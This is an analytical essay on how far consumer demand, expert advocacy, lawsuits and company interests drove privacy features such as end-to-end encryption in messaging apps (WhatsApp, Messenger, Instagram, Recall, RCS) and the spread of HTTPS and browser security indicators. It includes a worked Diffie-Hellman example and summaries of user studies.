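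Researchers with early copies of the software tested that reassurance. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database that was readable while the user was logged in. Malicious software running on the machine could copy months of someone's reading and typing at once. Alexander Hagenah then published TotalRecall, a small program that did the copying, so anyone who doubted the finding could repeat it. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had begun questioning Microsoft within days of the announcement.

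On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup, that opening it would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check, and that the database would be encrypted. Six days later it pulled the feature from the June launch. In September it described a redesign that kept the keys in protected hardware, processed the screenshots in an isolated part of memory, and let users remove Recall completely. It released that version to testers in November 2024 and to the public in April 2025, still as an opt-in feature.

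In this case the expert advocates came first, and their evidence was decisive on the technical point, since the June changes addressed their findings almost item by item. The reason Microsoft responded so quickly is less clear. A US government review board had severely criticised Microsoft's security that April, after a break-in to officials' email, and the company's president was due to answer questions in Congress on 13 June, the day Microsoft postponed Recall. That pressure may have led Microsoft to give in to researchers it would otherwise have argued with. Ordinary users complained loudly online, but none of them had the product, so none could stop using it. Microsoft may have feared that some buyers would avoid the new laptops, but the public record does not show whether it did.

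The opt-in also protects only the person who makes the choice. If one member of a group chat turns Recall on, it can store what everyone else writes. In May 2025 Signal made its Windows app block screenshots by default, using a setting meant for copy-protected video. Signal complained that Microsoft had given app makers no better way to keep their users' messages out of Recall.

### What the successful protests had in common

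Zoom and Microsoft had each made a reassuring claim that outsiders could disprove. A spokesperson's answer to one question disproved Zoom's claim, and a short program disproved Microsoft's claim about Recall. Consumers therefore did not have to decide whom to believe, which is the hardest step for consumer demand. WhatsApp could use the facts to rebut its critics, because many people feared for the privacy of messages that the update did not affect.

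The demands also differed. Zoom's critics asked for end-to-end encryption for all users, which is simple enough to state in a petition, and anyone can tell whether the company has provided it. The users leaving WhatsApp had no common demand, so a company that wanted to satisfy them would have had to guess how. Some wanted Facebook to stop receiving data it had received since 2016, others distrusted Facebook generally, and others were following their friends.

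Timing also helped the protests against Zoom and Microsoft. Neither Zoom's encryption nor Recall had shipped when the protests began, so the companies could change their plans without taking anything away from customers or dismantling a business. WhatsApp's critics, by contrast, were attacking an arrangement that was more than four years old and useful to its owner.

Having a rival to switch to seems to have mattered less than one might expect. WhatsApp's users had two good free alternatives, yet they gained the least from their protest. A rival did help Zoom's users by making it difficult for the company to claim that end-to-end encryption of group video was impossible. The cryptographer Matthew Green told The Intercept that it was "doable" and cited Apple's FaceTime as proof.

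One could object that none of this was consumer demand, because specialists found the faults, wrote the letters and chose the demands, while the public only added signatures. Even if all 70,000 signers used Zoom, they made up about one in 4,300 of its users. Nobody knows whether any of them cancelled an account, and free users had no payments to withhold. On this view, Mozilla, the EFF and Fight for the Future won the changes, and Mozilla gave consumers too much credit when it said that Zoom had "listened to consumers".

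Specialists did the work, as the objection says, but they had already tried without the public. Schneier and others attacked the paid-only plan as soon as Yuan confirmed it, and Zoom defended it. Zoom changed its mind two weeks later, after the campaign had collected tens of thousands of signatures. The signatures showed Zoom that the complaint had spread beyond people who read cryptography papers, at a time when schools and families were deciding which service to rely on. They may also have made the issue more attractive to senators. Because the senators' involvement and the consultations fell within the same two weeks, nobody can show that the signatures changed Zoom's decision. Recall suggests that experts can sometimes succeed without a petition, at least when they can give journalists a working demonstration and the company is already in trouble with its government.

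## End-to-end encryption in messaging, from WhatsApp's default to Instagram's withdrawal

The people who stayed with WhatsApp in 2021 were already using end-to-end encryption, though few had asked for it. WhatsApp had turned it on for everyone in 2016, without a mass petition like the one against Zoom. Instagram, which has the same owner, offered it as an option in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026, saying that hardly anyone used it.

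### How two phones agree on a key

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, the server relays scrambled text and has no key to unscramble it. The two phones have to establish a shared key by sending messages through that same server, without revealing the key to it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. Each phone keeps one number secret and sends the other a second number calculated from it.

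The method works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose Ana's and Ben's phones both start with the public numbers 2 and 29 and, after each calculation, keep only the remainder from dividing by 29.

1. Ana's phone picks the secret number 5. It calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 3, and sends Ben the 3.
2. Ben's phone picks the secret number 9. It calculates 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 19, and sends Ana the 19.
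3. Ana's phone raises Ben's 19 to the power of 5 and gets a remainder of 21.
4. Ben's phone raises Ana's 3 to the power of 9 and also gets 21.

Both phones have calculated the remainder when 2⁴⁵ is divided by 29, by different routes, so their answers must match. The server has received 2, 29, 3 and 19, but it needs either the 5 or the 9 to calculate 21. With numbers this small, it could try every possible secret. Messaging apps use a version of the method with secrets more than 70 digits long, and no existing computer could try them all.

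The Signal protocol, which WhatsApp uses, builds on this exchange. Each phone leaves public numbers on the server in advance, so Ana can write to Ben even when his phone is switched off. The phones also use a new key for every message, delete the old ones, and repeat the exchange with new secrets as Ana and Ben reply to each other. A thief who copies today's key can't use it to unlock last week's messages, and will usually lose access to new ones after a reply or two.

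The server can still read their messages, because Ana relies on it to deliver Ben's number. Suppose it picks a secret of its own, 4, and sends both phones 16 (2⁴) in place of each other's numbers. Ana's phone then arrives at 23 and Ben's at 24, and the server can calculate both. It can decrypt what Ana sends, read it, encrypt it again for Ben and pass it on, and neither of them will see anything wrong.

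Comparing safety codes exposes this trick. Each phone computes a code from its own public number and the one it received, which WhatsApp shows as 60 digits or a QR code. If the server passed the numbers on unchanged, both phones have 3 and 19, and the codes match. If it replaced each number with 16, Ana's phone has 3 and 16 while Ben's has 16 and 19, and the codes differ. Ana and Ben must compare the codes where the server can't interfere, ideally face to face.

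People who never compare codes rely on the company not to swap keys. Users who do compare them give everyone else some protection, because a company that swapped keys widely would risk being caught. WhatsApp has since added a public log of keys that automates part of the check.

### From PGP to a billion users

Strong encryption was available for free long before it was widely used. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Its users had to create keys, exchange them and decide which ones to trust. In an experiment by Whitten and Tygar, only a third of participants correctly signed and encrypted an email with a later version of PGP (recounted in Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, 2017). OTR, a 2004 system, encrypted online chats with keys that changed during the conversation, and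 it influenced the Signal protocol.

Using these tools could also look odd. Akgul, Abu-Salma and colleagues, in *Secrecy, Flagging, and Paranoia Revisited*, describe a 2006 study of an activist organisation whose members thought it was paranoid to encrypt everything routinely. If even activists felt that way, it is not surprising that PGP never spread to everyday messaging.

In 2011, Apple launched iMessage, which encrypted messages automatically. Apple's server distributed the public keys, so users didn't have to do anything and saw little sign of the encryption. But the service worked only between Apple devices, and in most countries the majority of phones run Android.

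Open Whisper Systems, a small project led by the programmer who goes by Moxie Marlinspike, developed the Signal protocol for its own free messaging apps and published the code. Grants paid for much of the work, including some from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances.

WhatsApp began using the protocol in November 2014, nine months after Facebook agreed to buy the company. At first it covered only text messages between Android phones. Over the next year and a half, WhatsApp extended the encryption to iPhones, group chats, calls, photos and files. WhatsApp's founders declared the work complete for more than a billion people in *end-to-end encryption*, their announcement of 5 April 2016. Anyone with the latest version of the app did not "have to do a thing" to turn it on.

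### Why WhatsApp encrypted everything

The founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, gave their reasons in that announcement: stolen records, governments' efforts to weaken encryption, and Koum's childhood in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. They did not claim that users had asked for encryption, although companies usually like to make such claims.

Founders are likely to describe their own motives favorably, but the history of Facebook's other messaging app, Messenger, gives some support to their account. Messenger adopted the same protocol in 2016, and its users had read the same news about surveillance, yet Facebook kept encryption optional there for seven years. Since the two apps shared an owner and could use the same free code, something specific to WhatsApp must explain the difference. It may have been the founders' convictions, or it may have been that WhatsApp carried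 no advertising at the time and so lost little by making itself unable to read messages. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Koum and Acton also disliked advertising. Acton later put $50 million of his own money into the foundation that runs Signal, which suggests that he wanted more than good publicity.

Open Whisper Systems' free code probably determined how soon WhatsApp adopted end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp had only about fifty engineers in 2015, and designing a new encryption protocol is slow, specialised work that is easy to get wrong. Apple had shown that a rich company could build its own, so the code was not strictly necessary, but it made the encryption the founders wanted easier to add.

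Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance by American and British agencies began in June 2013, seventeen months before WhatsApp's first end-to-end encrypted messages. The disclosures could have influenced WhatsApp's decision, and they gave American companies a reason to reassure foreign customers. But they can't explain iMessage, which launched two years before the disclosures, and they didn't lead Facebook to encrypt Messenger by default. Their main effect was probably to help engineers and executives who already cared about encryption persuade their colleagues.

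The best evidence for user demand comes from Germany. De Luca, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Expert and Non-Expert Attitudes towards (Secure) Instant Messaging*, surveyed 1,510 Android users in Germany, Britain and the United States in spring 2015. Among German respondents, 10.7 per cent used Threema, a Swiss app marketed as secure, compared with 1.2 per cent in each of the other two countries. About 13 per cent of German respondents gave privacy or security as their main reason for choosing a messaging app, the third most common reason there.

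A WhatsApp manager might have worried about Germany given those figures. But the service as a whole passed 800 million users that April and a billion within another year, and people were joining whether or not their messages were encrypted. By the attribution test, user demand was present but weak; the founders chose to encrypt, and the company's owner let them go ahead.

### What users made of it

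Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 people in Britain, most of them students, about the messaging apps they used and why. Fifty said that the apps they used most were the ones most of their contacts used. No one used PGP, and two had given up an OTR-based program because they had too few people to talk to on it.

Only three of the 60 could explain how end-to-end encryption differs from ordinary encryption, which lets the company's server read the messages. Others described encryption as a second password, or as sending text in ones and zeros that only computer scientists can read. Just one could explain what a safety code was for. Fifty-four believed that the company could access every message it carried. Most also thought that no app could keep out a government or a skilled hacker, which left them little reason to switch to a safer one.

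Their own precautions were often ingenious. One woman sent two digits of a PIN through Telegram's ordinary chats and two through its encrypted ones, because she thought of them as separate channels. She otherwise used the ordinary chats even for private conversations, although she had joined Telegram because her father told her it was secure. Forty people took good sound quality and reliable delivery as signs that an app was secure, reasoning that developers who were good at those things would be good at security too. That is a fairly reasonable inference for someone who can't inspect the code, but it lets companies gain users' trust by improving audio quality without improving security.

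De Luca and colleagues found similar confusion in their larger survey, and friends were again the main reason for choosing an app. Of the people who said they used secure or encrypted messaging, 104 listed no app that the researchers counted as secure. Meanwhile, 17 people who used Threema or Open Whisper Systems' app said they had never heard of encrypted messaging or did not use it. The researchers treated WhatsApp as encrypted only between phone and server. But it had already begun encrypting Android messages end to end, so some of the 104 may have been right, though they had no way of knowing.

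Akgul and colleagues tested how the wording of a security claim affects people's view of an app. They showed 357 Americans an app-store page for an imaginary messaging app, which described its communications as "secure", "encrypted", "end-to-end encrypted" or "military-grade encrypted". Compared with "secure", the words "encrypted" and "military-grade encrypted" made people think the app more suitable for private matters, but the precise term, "end-to-end encrypted", did not. An honest company that uses the correct term may therefore get less credit than a competitor that makes a vaguer and grander claim, much as the lemons model would predict.

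In the same experiment, though, participants thought Inara was just as suitable for everyday chat when it encrypted everything automatically, so companies have little reason to fear that default encryption will make an ordinary app seem sinister.

To help people compare apps, the EFF had published a Secure Messaging Scorecard in 2014 that marked each app on seven security properties. When Abu-Salma and colleagues gave their participants ten minutes with the scorecard, most misunderstood four of the seven. The other three concerned openness, such as whether outsiders could read the code. Participants counted these against an app because they assumed that security depends on secrecy, so the scorecard could have led some readers to prefer the wrong apps.

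The scorecard may have worked better on companies, since they employ people who understand it. WhatsApp earned two marks out of seven when the EFF first published the chart, and the company announced its first encryption two weeks later. Two weeks is too short to build such a feature, so the scorecard did not start the project. Poor public scores could still have helped engineers at other companies make the case for better security to their managers, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

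### Messenger, Discord and texts between iPhones and Androids

Messenger took much longer than WhatsApp to encrypt messages by default. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised encrypted messaging across the company's products. That October, ministers from the United States, Britain and Australia asked him not to proceed unless police could still get access. In August 2022 court papers showed that the company, by then called Meta, had given Nebraska police a mother and daughter's Messenger chats in an abortion case. A few days later Meta announced a test of default encryption, which it said was unrelated to the case. It made encryption the default in December 2023.

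Some of Meta's reasoning is on record because Nevada sued over Messenger's default encryption. The Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026) summarises testimony from Messenger's head of product that iMessage had been encrypted since 2011 and that an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of young Americans used it. Another Meta executive cited Signal and Google's texting service as further examples. Meta was defending itself in court and had an interest in describing the feature as normal. Still, competition probably made the decision easier, because a company has less to explain when several rivals already encrypt by default.

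Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, began encrypting voice and video calls end to end in September 2024, and from March 2026 it required every app that joins its calls to support this. It kept the ability to read text messages so that it could moderate them. Discord had not faced a public campaign on the scale of the one against Zoom. It encrypted the communications it had the least use for accessing, roughly as WhatsApp did when it sold no advertising.

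Texts between iPhones and Android phones were the last large gap. They long travelled as SMS, which has no end-to-end encryption. Google had spent years urging Apple, partly through a public campaign, to adopt RCS, the newer standard used by Google's own texting app. In 2022 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, replied that he did not hear Apple's users asking for it. Cook had a commercial reason to think so, because awkward messaging with Android phones helps sell iPhones, but he could hardly have said it if many customers had been complaining. Apple adopted RCS in 2024 without end-to-end encryption between iPhones and Android phones, and promised in March 2025 to add it.

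End-to-end encryption for RCS chats between iPhones and Android phones arrived in May 2026 with an iPhone update. Klosowski (2026) writes for the EFF in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* that it is on by default if the customer's carrier supports it. He presents it as a success for the EFF's "Encrypt It Already" campaign, which presses named companies to add particular encryption features, and calls it "delivery on a promise both Google and Apple made".

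The promise predates the campaign, so the EFF can't take credit for the original decision, but it can make delay more embarrassing. Companies often announce a privacy feature, receive praise for it, and then put off the work in favor of projects that earn money. Few users keep track of what a company said a year ago. A list of overdue promises takes little work to maintain and is easy for journalists to use. Outsiders can't tell whether this one sped up the RCS update.

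### Instagram's optional encryption

Zuckerberg's 2019 promise covered Instagram too, but his executives had doubts. Sifaoui cites documents from a New Mexico lawsuit in which the head of content policy warned that Zuckerberg was making "gross misstatements of our ability to conduct safety operations" once messages were encrypted.

In December 2023, Messenger made encryption the default, while Instagram introduced it only as an option and only in some regions. Davis, in *Instagram’s Encryption U-Turn and the Unfulfilled Promises of Data Protection*, notes that users had to find the setting and turn it on separately for each conversation. On 13 March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove the option on 8 May, and it did. A spokesperson said, without giving a figure, that "very few people were opting in" and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp.

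Low use of an opt-in feature is weak evidence about demand, as Sifaoui objected, but Meta's reason could still be true. Davis points out that running encrypted and unencrypted messaging side by side complicates both engineering and moderation. The added complexity is much the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million, so low use can be a real reason to drop a feature even when the company's own design caused the low use.

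Meta may have had other motives. Without encryption, it can again scan messages for moderation, AI training and advertising. Sifaoui adds that eleven days after the cutoff, a new federal law, the Take It Down Act, would start giving platforms 48 hours after a request to remove intimate images posted without consent. This seems a weaker explanation, because platforms have to act only when somebody complains and can comply without scanning everyone's messages in advance.

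The lawsuit fits the dates better. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children, and PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* gives the trial dates. The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026, so Meta announced the removal in its sixth week. The jury then imposed a $375 million penalty. A second trial, before a judge alone, opened on 4 May to decide what Meta must change, and Instagram's encryption ended four days later. According to *Meta threatens leaving new mexico* (2026), the state wanted the judge to ban end-to-end encryption for minors. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and Meta has not said that the case influenced its decision, but the case gave Meta an obvious reason to drop a little-used feature that the state was attacking.

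The child-safety argument against end-to-end encryption deserves consideration. A company that can read messages on its servers can compare pictures with known images of child abuse and report matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. End-to-end encryption prevents this. In an analysis that Sifaoui also cites from the case, Meta projected that default encryption could reduce its reports by around 65 per cent.

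That is a large loss, though the number of reports is an imperfect measure of the number of children protected. The commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children testified that most of the tips it received from Meta were "junk". Police needed a warrant to look at about three quarters of the tips, because no one at Meta had reviewed them first. Some of the most promising protections don't require reading messages. According to one internal Meta record, a single feature, which suggests people the user may know, was responsible for 80 per cent of improper connections between adults and minors. Meta can stop recommending children to strangers whether or not it encrypts their messages. Such protections don't help when abuse takes place between people who already know each other, and in those cases privacy does conflict with detection.

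On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards treatment and prevention. He also ordered it to leave Instagram's messages without end-to-end encryption for five years (New Mexico Courts, 2026; Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*), but did not change encryption on Meta's other two services. The judgment compares Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution is the sexual exploitation of children and psychological harm to them (New Mexico Courts, 2026).

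| Meta service | Encryption optional from | On by default from | After the August 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | – | 2014–2016, in stages | Unchanged |
| Messenger | 2016 | December 2023 | Unchanged |
| Instagram | December 2023 | Never | Must stay off for five years |

The judge spared WhatsApp because it does not recommend people or content and so, in his view, did not contribute to the harm. That reasoning might not protect Messenger, since Facebook does suggest new contacts. In practice the ruling left each service's encryption as it was in August. If Meta had still offered optional encryption on Instagram then, the judge would have had to decide whether to order its removal. Meta had already removed it, and now can't easily restore it in New Mexico.

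Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the ruling's measures apply only in New Mexico and that Meta plans to appeal. According to PPC Land, an appeal can stop the five-year period from running if Meta posts a bond.

Critics worry about the precedent. Schneier, in *New Mexico’s Meta Ruling and Encryption*, relays Mike Masnick's warning that the state had used Messenger's 2023 encryption as evidence against Meta, making a security improvement a source of liability. After the August decision, Masnick objected in Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026) that judges lack the expertise to design software, though he conceded that Meta itself had suggested many of the changes. The worry about liability is reasonable, but so far the courts have been more cautious than the states suing Meta. Nevada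 also wanted Messenger's default encryption switched off for minors, but the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026) describes a narrower preliminary order, which bars Meta from misleading young Nevadans about the safety of that encryption.

Davis argues that the EU's data-protection regulation, which requires privacy-protective default settings, obliged Instagram to encrypt messages from the start. Meta could hardly call this impractical, since it already encrypted messages on WhatsApp and Messenger. Davis admits that commentators have called the provision a "hollow norm", and a regulator would have to bring a case to test whether they are right.

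All three services faced pressure over child safety, and only the one with optional encryption lost it. Instagram also introduces strangers to each other far more than WhatsApp does, so defaults were not the only difference between them. But removing encryption from Instagram affected only the few people who had found the setting. Removing it from WhatsApp would have affected every user, and some might have left for another app, as some did for Signal in 2021.

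### Britain's demand on Apple

Britain has gone further than the American states by demanding access to data that Apple had made unreadable to itself. The dispute concerns backups, a common way around encrypted messaging. Two people's phones may exchange messages that Apple can't read, but if either phone backs them up to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, Apple may hold a key to the copy. In 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an opt-in setting that encrypts most of what a customer keeps on iCloud, including backups, with keys that Apple doesn't hold.

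In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into this data, under a surveillance law that also forbids companies to reveal such orders. The press found out in February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. The company said it had never built a back door and never would. Apple challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance powers, and in April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the bare facts of the case secret.

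The most effective pressure on Britain came from another government. The original order reportedly applied to customers worldwide, and American politicians of both parties objected. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October newspapers reported that Britain had issued a second order, limited to British users' data. Apple had still not restored the setting in Britain, though customers elsewhere could still use it.

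## Browser security indicators and the spread of HTTPS

The trick that Ana and Ben could detect by comparing safety codes also works against websites. Someone running a café's wifi can pose as a shop to its customer and as the customer to the shop. Customers won't phone the shop to compare 60-digit codes, so HTTPS, the encrypted and authenticated version of the protocol that carries web pages, has the browser check the site's identity for them. Few people sought out HTTPS, but its share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser rose from less than half in 2015 to nearly all around 2020.

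### What HTTPS protects

Plain HTTP sends pages and whatever people type into them as readable text through the wifi router, the internet provider and any other networks on the way. Anyone who controls one of those can copy or change the text. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, describes three protections that HTTPS adds: outsiders on the network can't read the traffic, they can't alter it, and the browser verifies that it has reached the site named in the address bar.

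The last of these depends on certificates. The owner of example-shop.com gets one from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for websites' names. The owner first proves that they control the name, for instance by placing a file the authority chooses on the site. The authority then signs a certificate tying the name to the site's public key. When a customer connects, the site sends the certificate and uses the matching secret key to sign part of the exchange. The browser checks both signatures, the name and the expiry date, and the two sides calculate a shared key much as the phones did. The person running the café's wifi can copy the certificate, which is public, but can't sign anything with the shop's secret key, so if they try to pose as the shop, the browser stops and shows an error.

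Even with HTTPS, network operators can see how much data passes and usually which site it is going to. The shop can read everything its customers send, whereas a company carrying end-to-end encrypted messages cannot read them. HTTPS also gives no assurance that the shop is honest. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls examp1e-shop.com, with a digit in place of a letter, but need not check why the applicant wants that name. A customer fooled by the name can therefore have a private, tamper-proof connection to a fraudulent site.

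### What people read into the padlock

Netscape, an early browser maker, created HTTPS so that people could safely send credit card numbers. *History of HTTPS Usage* (jefftk, 2018) quotes a 1995 report that Netscape charged $1,495 for its basic server software and $5,000 for a version that could take cards securely. For years the padlock therefore appeared mainly on shop and bank pages. Looking for it was decent advice, because most fraudsters did not bother to get a certificate.

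Even banks found HTTPS inconvenient. In the mid-2000s, three of the five largest American banks put login boxes on unencrypted home pages. The password travelled encrypted, but an attacker could have altered the page to send it somewhere else. Bank of America explained in a note why customers would see no padlock and assured them that they were safe.

*It builds trust with the customers*, by the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about what the padlock meant. Users could choose several answers, and the most popular were "the website is secure" (74 per cent) and "the connection to the website is secure" (70 per cent). About half thought it was safe to enter data. Only 11 per cent expected a secure connection and nothing else, while 59 per cent expected a secure connection along with other protections. The remaining 30 per cent expected only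 other things, such as protection from phishing (fake sites that steal passwords).

The researchers count both of the last two groups as having misconceptions, which gives the 89 per cent figure. This standard is strict because someone who ticks both "connection" and "website" may only be using the terms loosely, and a list of options encourages extra ticks. These explanations apply less well to the 30 per cent who didn't tick "connection" at all.

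Users showed better understanding in an earlier Google survey. In *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues asked 733 people about the green lock just after they had seen it on a real page, and most answers were at least partly right. But the volunteers were overwhelmingly men, and many had heard of the study from technology news sites, so ordinary users probably understood less.

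Misreading the padlock can make people too trusting. The later survey first showed participants a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. Among those who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement of the shop, 88 per cent of people who misunderstood the icon found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 per cent of people who understood it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and others in which more people clicked on phishing links, or entered passwords on phishing sites, when they saw signs of HTTPS.

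In the same survey, 74 per cent said they would probably continue with an order when the picture included the padlock, compared with 53 per cent when a neutral settings icon replaced it and 50 per cent when there was no icon. The padlock therefore mattered to people whom a researcher had just asked to judge a shop's security from a still image, but the figures are a poor guide to what people do when they shop. In an older laboratory study by Schechter and colleagues, every participant who was asked to log in to a bank did so even though the padlock was missing.

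Google went ahead anyway, announcing the change in May 2023 in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). Chrome on computers showed the settings icon from version 117 that September. The announcement, in a passage quoted by Chrome Unboxed, calls the lock "a remnant of an era where HTTPS was uncommon" and says Internet Explorer once interrupted users to tell them a connection was secure. Google's other reason, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*, was that nearly all phishing sites now used HTTPS too. If the survey's results were taken literally, unfamiliar shops would have lost more than a quarter of their orders from Chrome users, which would have been hard to miss.

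### The company name in the address bar

An ordinary certificate doesn't identify the company behind a website. A company could pay more and undergo a check lasting days or weeks to get an Extended Validation certificate, which contained its legal name. Browsers showed that name beside the address. A PayPal customer used to seeing "PayPal, Inc." was supposed to grow suspicious if it was missing.

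For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1 per cent of people using the standard version of Chrome and kept it for another 1 per cent. Each group included millions of users. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) compared what the two groups did on sites with these certificates.

| Behaviour | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to these sites' pages, per 100 page visits anywhere | 6.18 | 6.18 |
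| Forms submitted, per 100 visits to these pages | 43.45 | 43.49 |
| Saved card details used, per 100 times Chrome offered them | 55.52 | 55.91 |
| Downloads started, per 100 visits to these pages | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Site information panel opened, per 100 visits to these pages | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People clicked on the name more often than on a bare padlock, either out of curiosity or by accident because it was larger, but the name barely changed their other behavior. The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most-visited sites. On one of them, people who didn't see the name made about four fewer visits each, a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. That measure didn't account for how much people browsed overall, so the difference may mean little.

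This is much stronger evidence than the padlock survey because people didn't know their reactions were being observed. But the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 0.3 forms per 100 visits, or about one form in 145, and the data would not show whether people had typed in a throwaway password. More importantly, the people in the experiment were on genuine sites. Their situation resembles an attack in which the fake site copies everything except the certificate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a missing name would help someone who had already noticed an odd address.

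The company name could also mislead users. The financial site mint.com displayed "Intuit Inc.", and a researcher had shown that someone could register a company elsewhere under a famous company's name and get a certificate for it. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a PayPal or HSBC login page, some with the wrong country code beside the company's name. No more than 8 per cent in any group remarked on it. One who did wrote that they had never noticed the "MX" for Mexico before but that it seemed legitimate.

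Apple had already removed the company name from Safari's address bar, and in the autumn of 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that users had to click to open. Companies had paid extra for an indicator that their customers hardly used, and there is no sign that customers objected to its removal.

### Warning about pages without HTTPS

Google's researchers had meanwhile found that people understood Chrome's symbol for an unencrypted page, a small white sheet of paper, far less well than the lock. When Felt and colleagues asked 596 of their tech-savvy volunteers what the symbol meant, 21 per cent said that something was not secure or not encrypted. Others took it for the site's logo or the mark of a normal page, and a few thought it meant the page was secure.

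In a September 2016 post on its Chromium Blog, Google noted that users don't read a missing "secure" icon as a warning, and that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Clearly labeling all the pages without HTTPS would have put a red alert on every second page and taught people to ignore the alerts.

Google therefore began with the riskiest pages and extended the label as HTTPS spread. From January 2017 Chrome showed "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In October it extended the label to unencrypted pages where the user typed anything, and to all unencrypted pages opened in Incognito, its private browsing mode. In July 2018 it began labeling all unencrypted pages. Firefox also began warning about password entry on unencrypted pages in early 2017.

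The indicator's wording affected how safe people expected to feel. In a separate test by Felt and colleagues, with about 300 people for each version, 40 per cent said they would feel "not at all safe" on a page with a black warning circle and the letters "http". When "Not secure" replaced the letters, 58 per cent said so. As with the padlock, people were predicting their own reactions.

The label may work even if most visitors ignore it, because website owners see it too. *Say “yes” to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017), by the product manager for Chrome security, reports that Google wanted to give owners a reason to improve their sites as well as inform visitors. If the label scares off one in a hundred customers from a shop with sales of $20,000 a month, the shop loses $200 a month, and by 2017 it could get a certificate for free. The owner doesn't know how many customers will leave, and the words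 "Not secure" beside the company's name are embarrassing in any case. A missing padlock had put much less pressure on owners, because every other unencrypted site looked the same.

The label bypassed most of the steps that consumer demand usually depends on. For it to work, only the site's owner had to worry that some visitors might leave.

Google had its own interest in the spread of HTTPS. HTTPS stops internet providers from reading what people do on a page or inserting their own advertising into it, but Google can still see some of that activity through its search engine and the advertising it runs on many of those pages. The security benefit is real, but this interest helps explain why Google put so much work into other people's websites. *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (Schechter, 2017) describes a Google project to get outside sites to adopt HTTPS by finding the main obstacles and trying to remove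 them one at a time.

### What drove the growth

According to Google's figures in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), HTTPS accounted for about 30 to 45 per cent of page loads in 2015, depending on the type of device, and 95 to 99 per cent around 2020. Growth nearly stopped after that.

Such percentages depend heavily on the method. Felt, Barnes and colleagues imagine two people who search Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10 per cent of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other presses "back" to return to Google between results, which raises the share to 50 per cent.

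Mozilla's long-running series for Firefox shows a lower HTTPS share, rising from under 30 per cent in 2014 to just over 80 per cent in 2024. In *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues explain that the old method undercounts HTTPS. Using new measurements from early 2025, they found that 92 per cent of page loads ended up encrypted, 5.5 per cent went to local addresses such as a home router's settings page, and 2.4 per cent were ordinary unencrypted pages. Without the local addresses, the encrypted share is about 97 per cent, close to Chrome's figure.

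Page-load figures also reflect the choices of a few large companies. In February 2017 most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, mostly because of what large companies had done, but only 40 per cent of roughly a million popular sites supported it, and 10 per cent sent visitors to it automatically.

Gmail began offering HTTPS for the whole session in 2008, as an option, and made it the default in January 2010. Most other big services encrypted little besides the login. In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a Firefox add-on that let anyone in a café take over the Facebook or Twitter accounts of people on the same wifi. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months later, and Twitter did so two months after that. Firesheep let anybody repeat an expert's finding, as did the program that copied Recall's database. The timing makes Firesheep a likely cause of both changes, although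 the companies could already have been working on them.

After the Snowden disclosures, at least one decision-maker directly cited surveillance as a reason to adopt HTTPS faster. The foundation behind Wikipedia wrote in August 2013 that it would speed up its move because American surveillance appeared to target the site. Facebook made HTTPS the default a month after the first disclosures, but it had announced that aim in 2011. jefftk, a programmer at Google, thinks the disclosures had a larger effect on technical people, who had thought of HTTPS as something for payments and logins and now wanted it everywhere. That seems right, but it is one participant's recollection. Two years after the disclosures, most page loads were still unencrypted.

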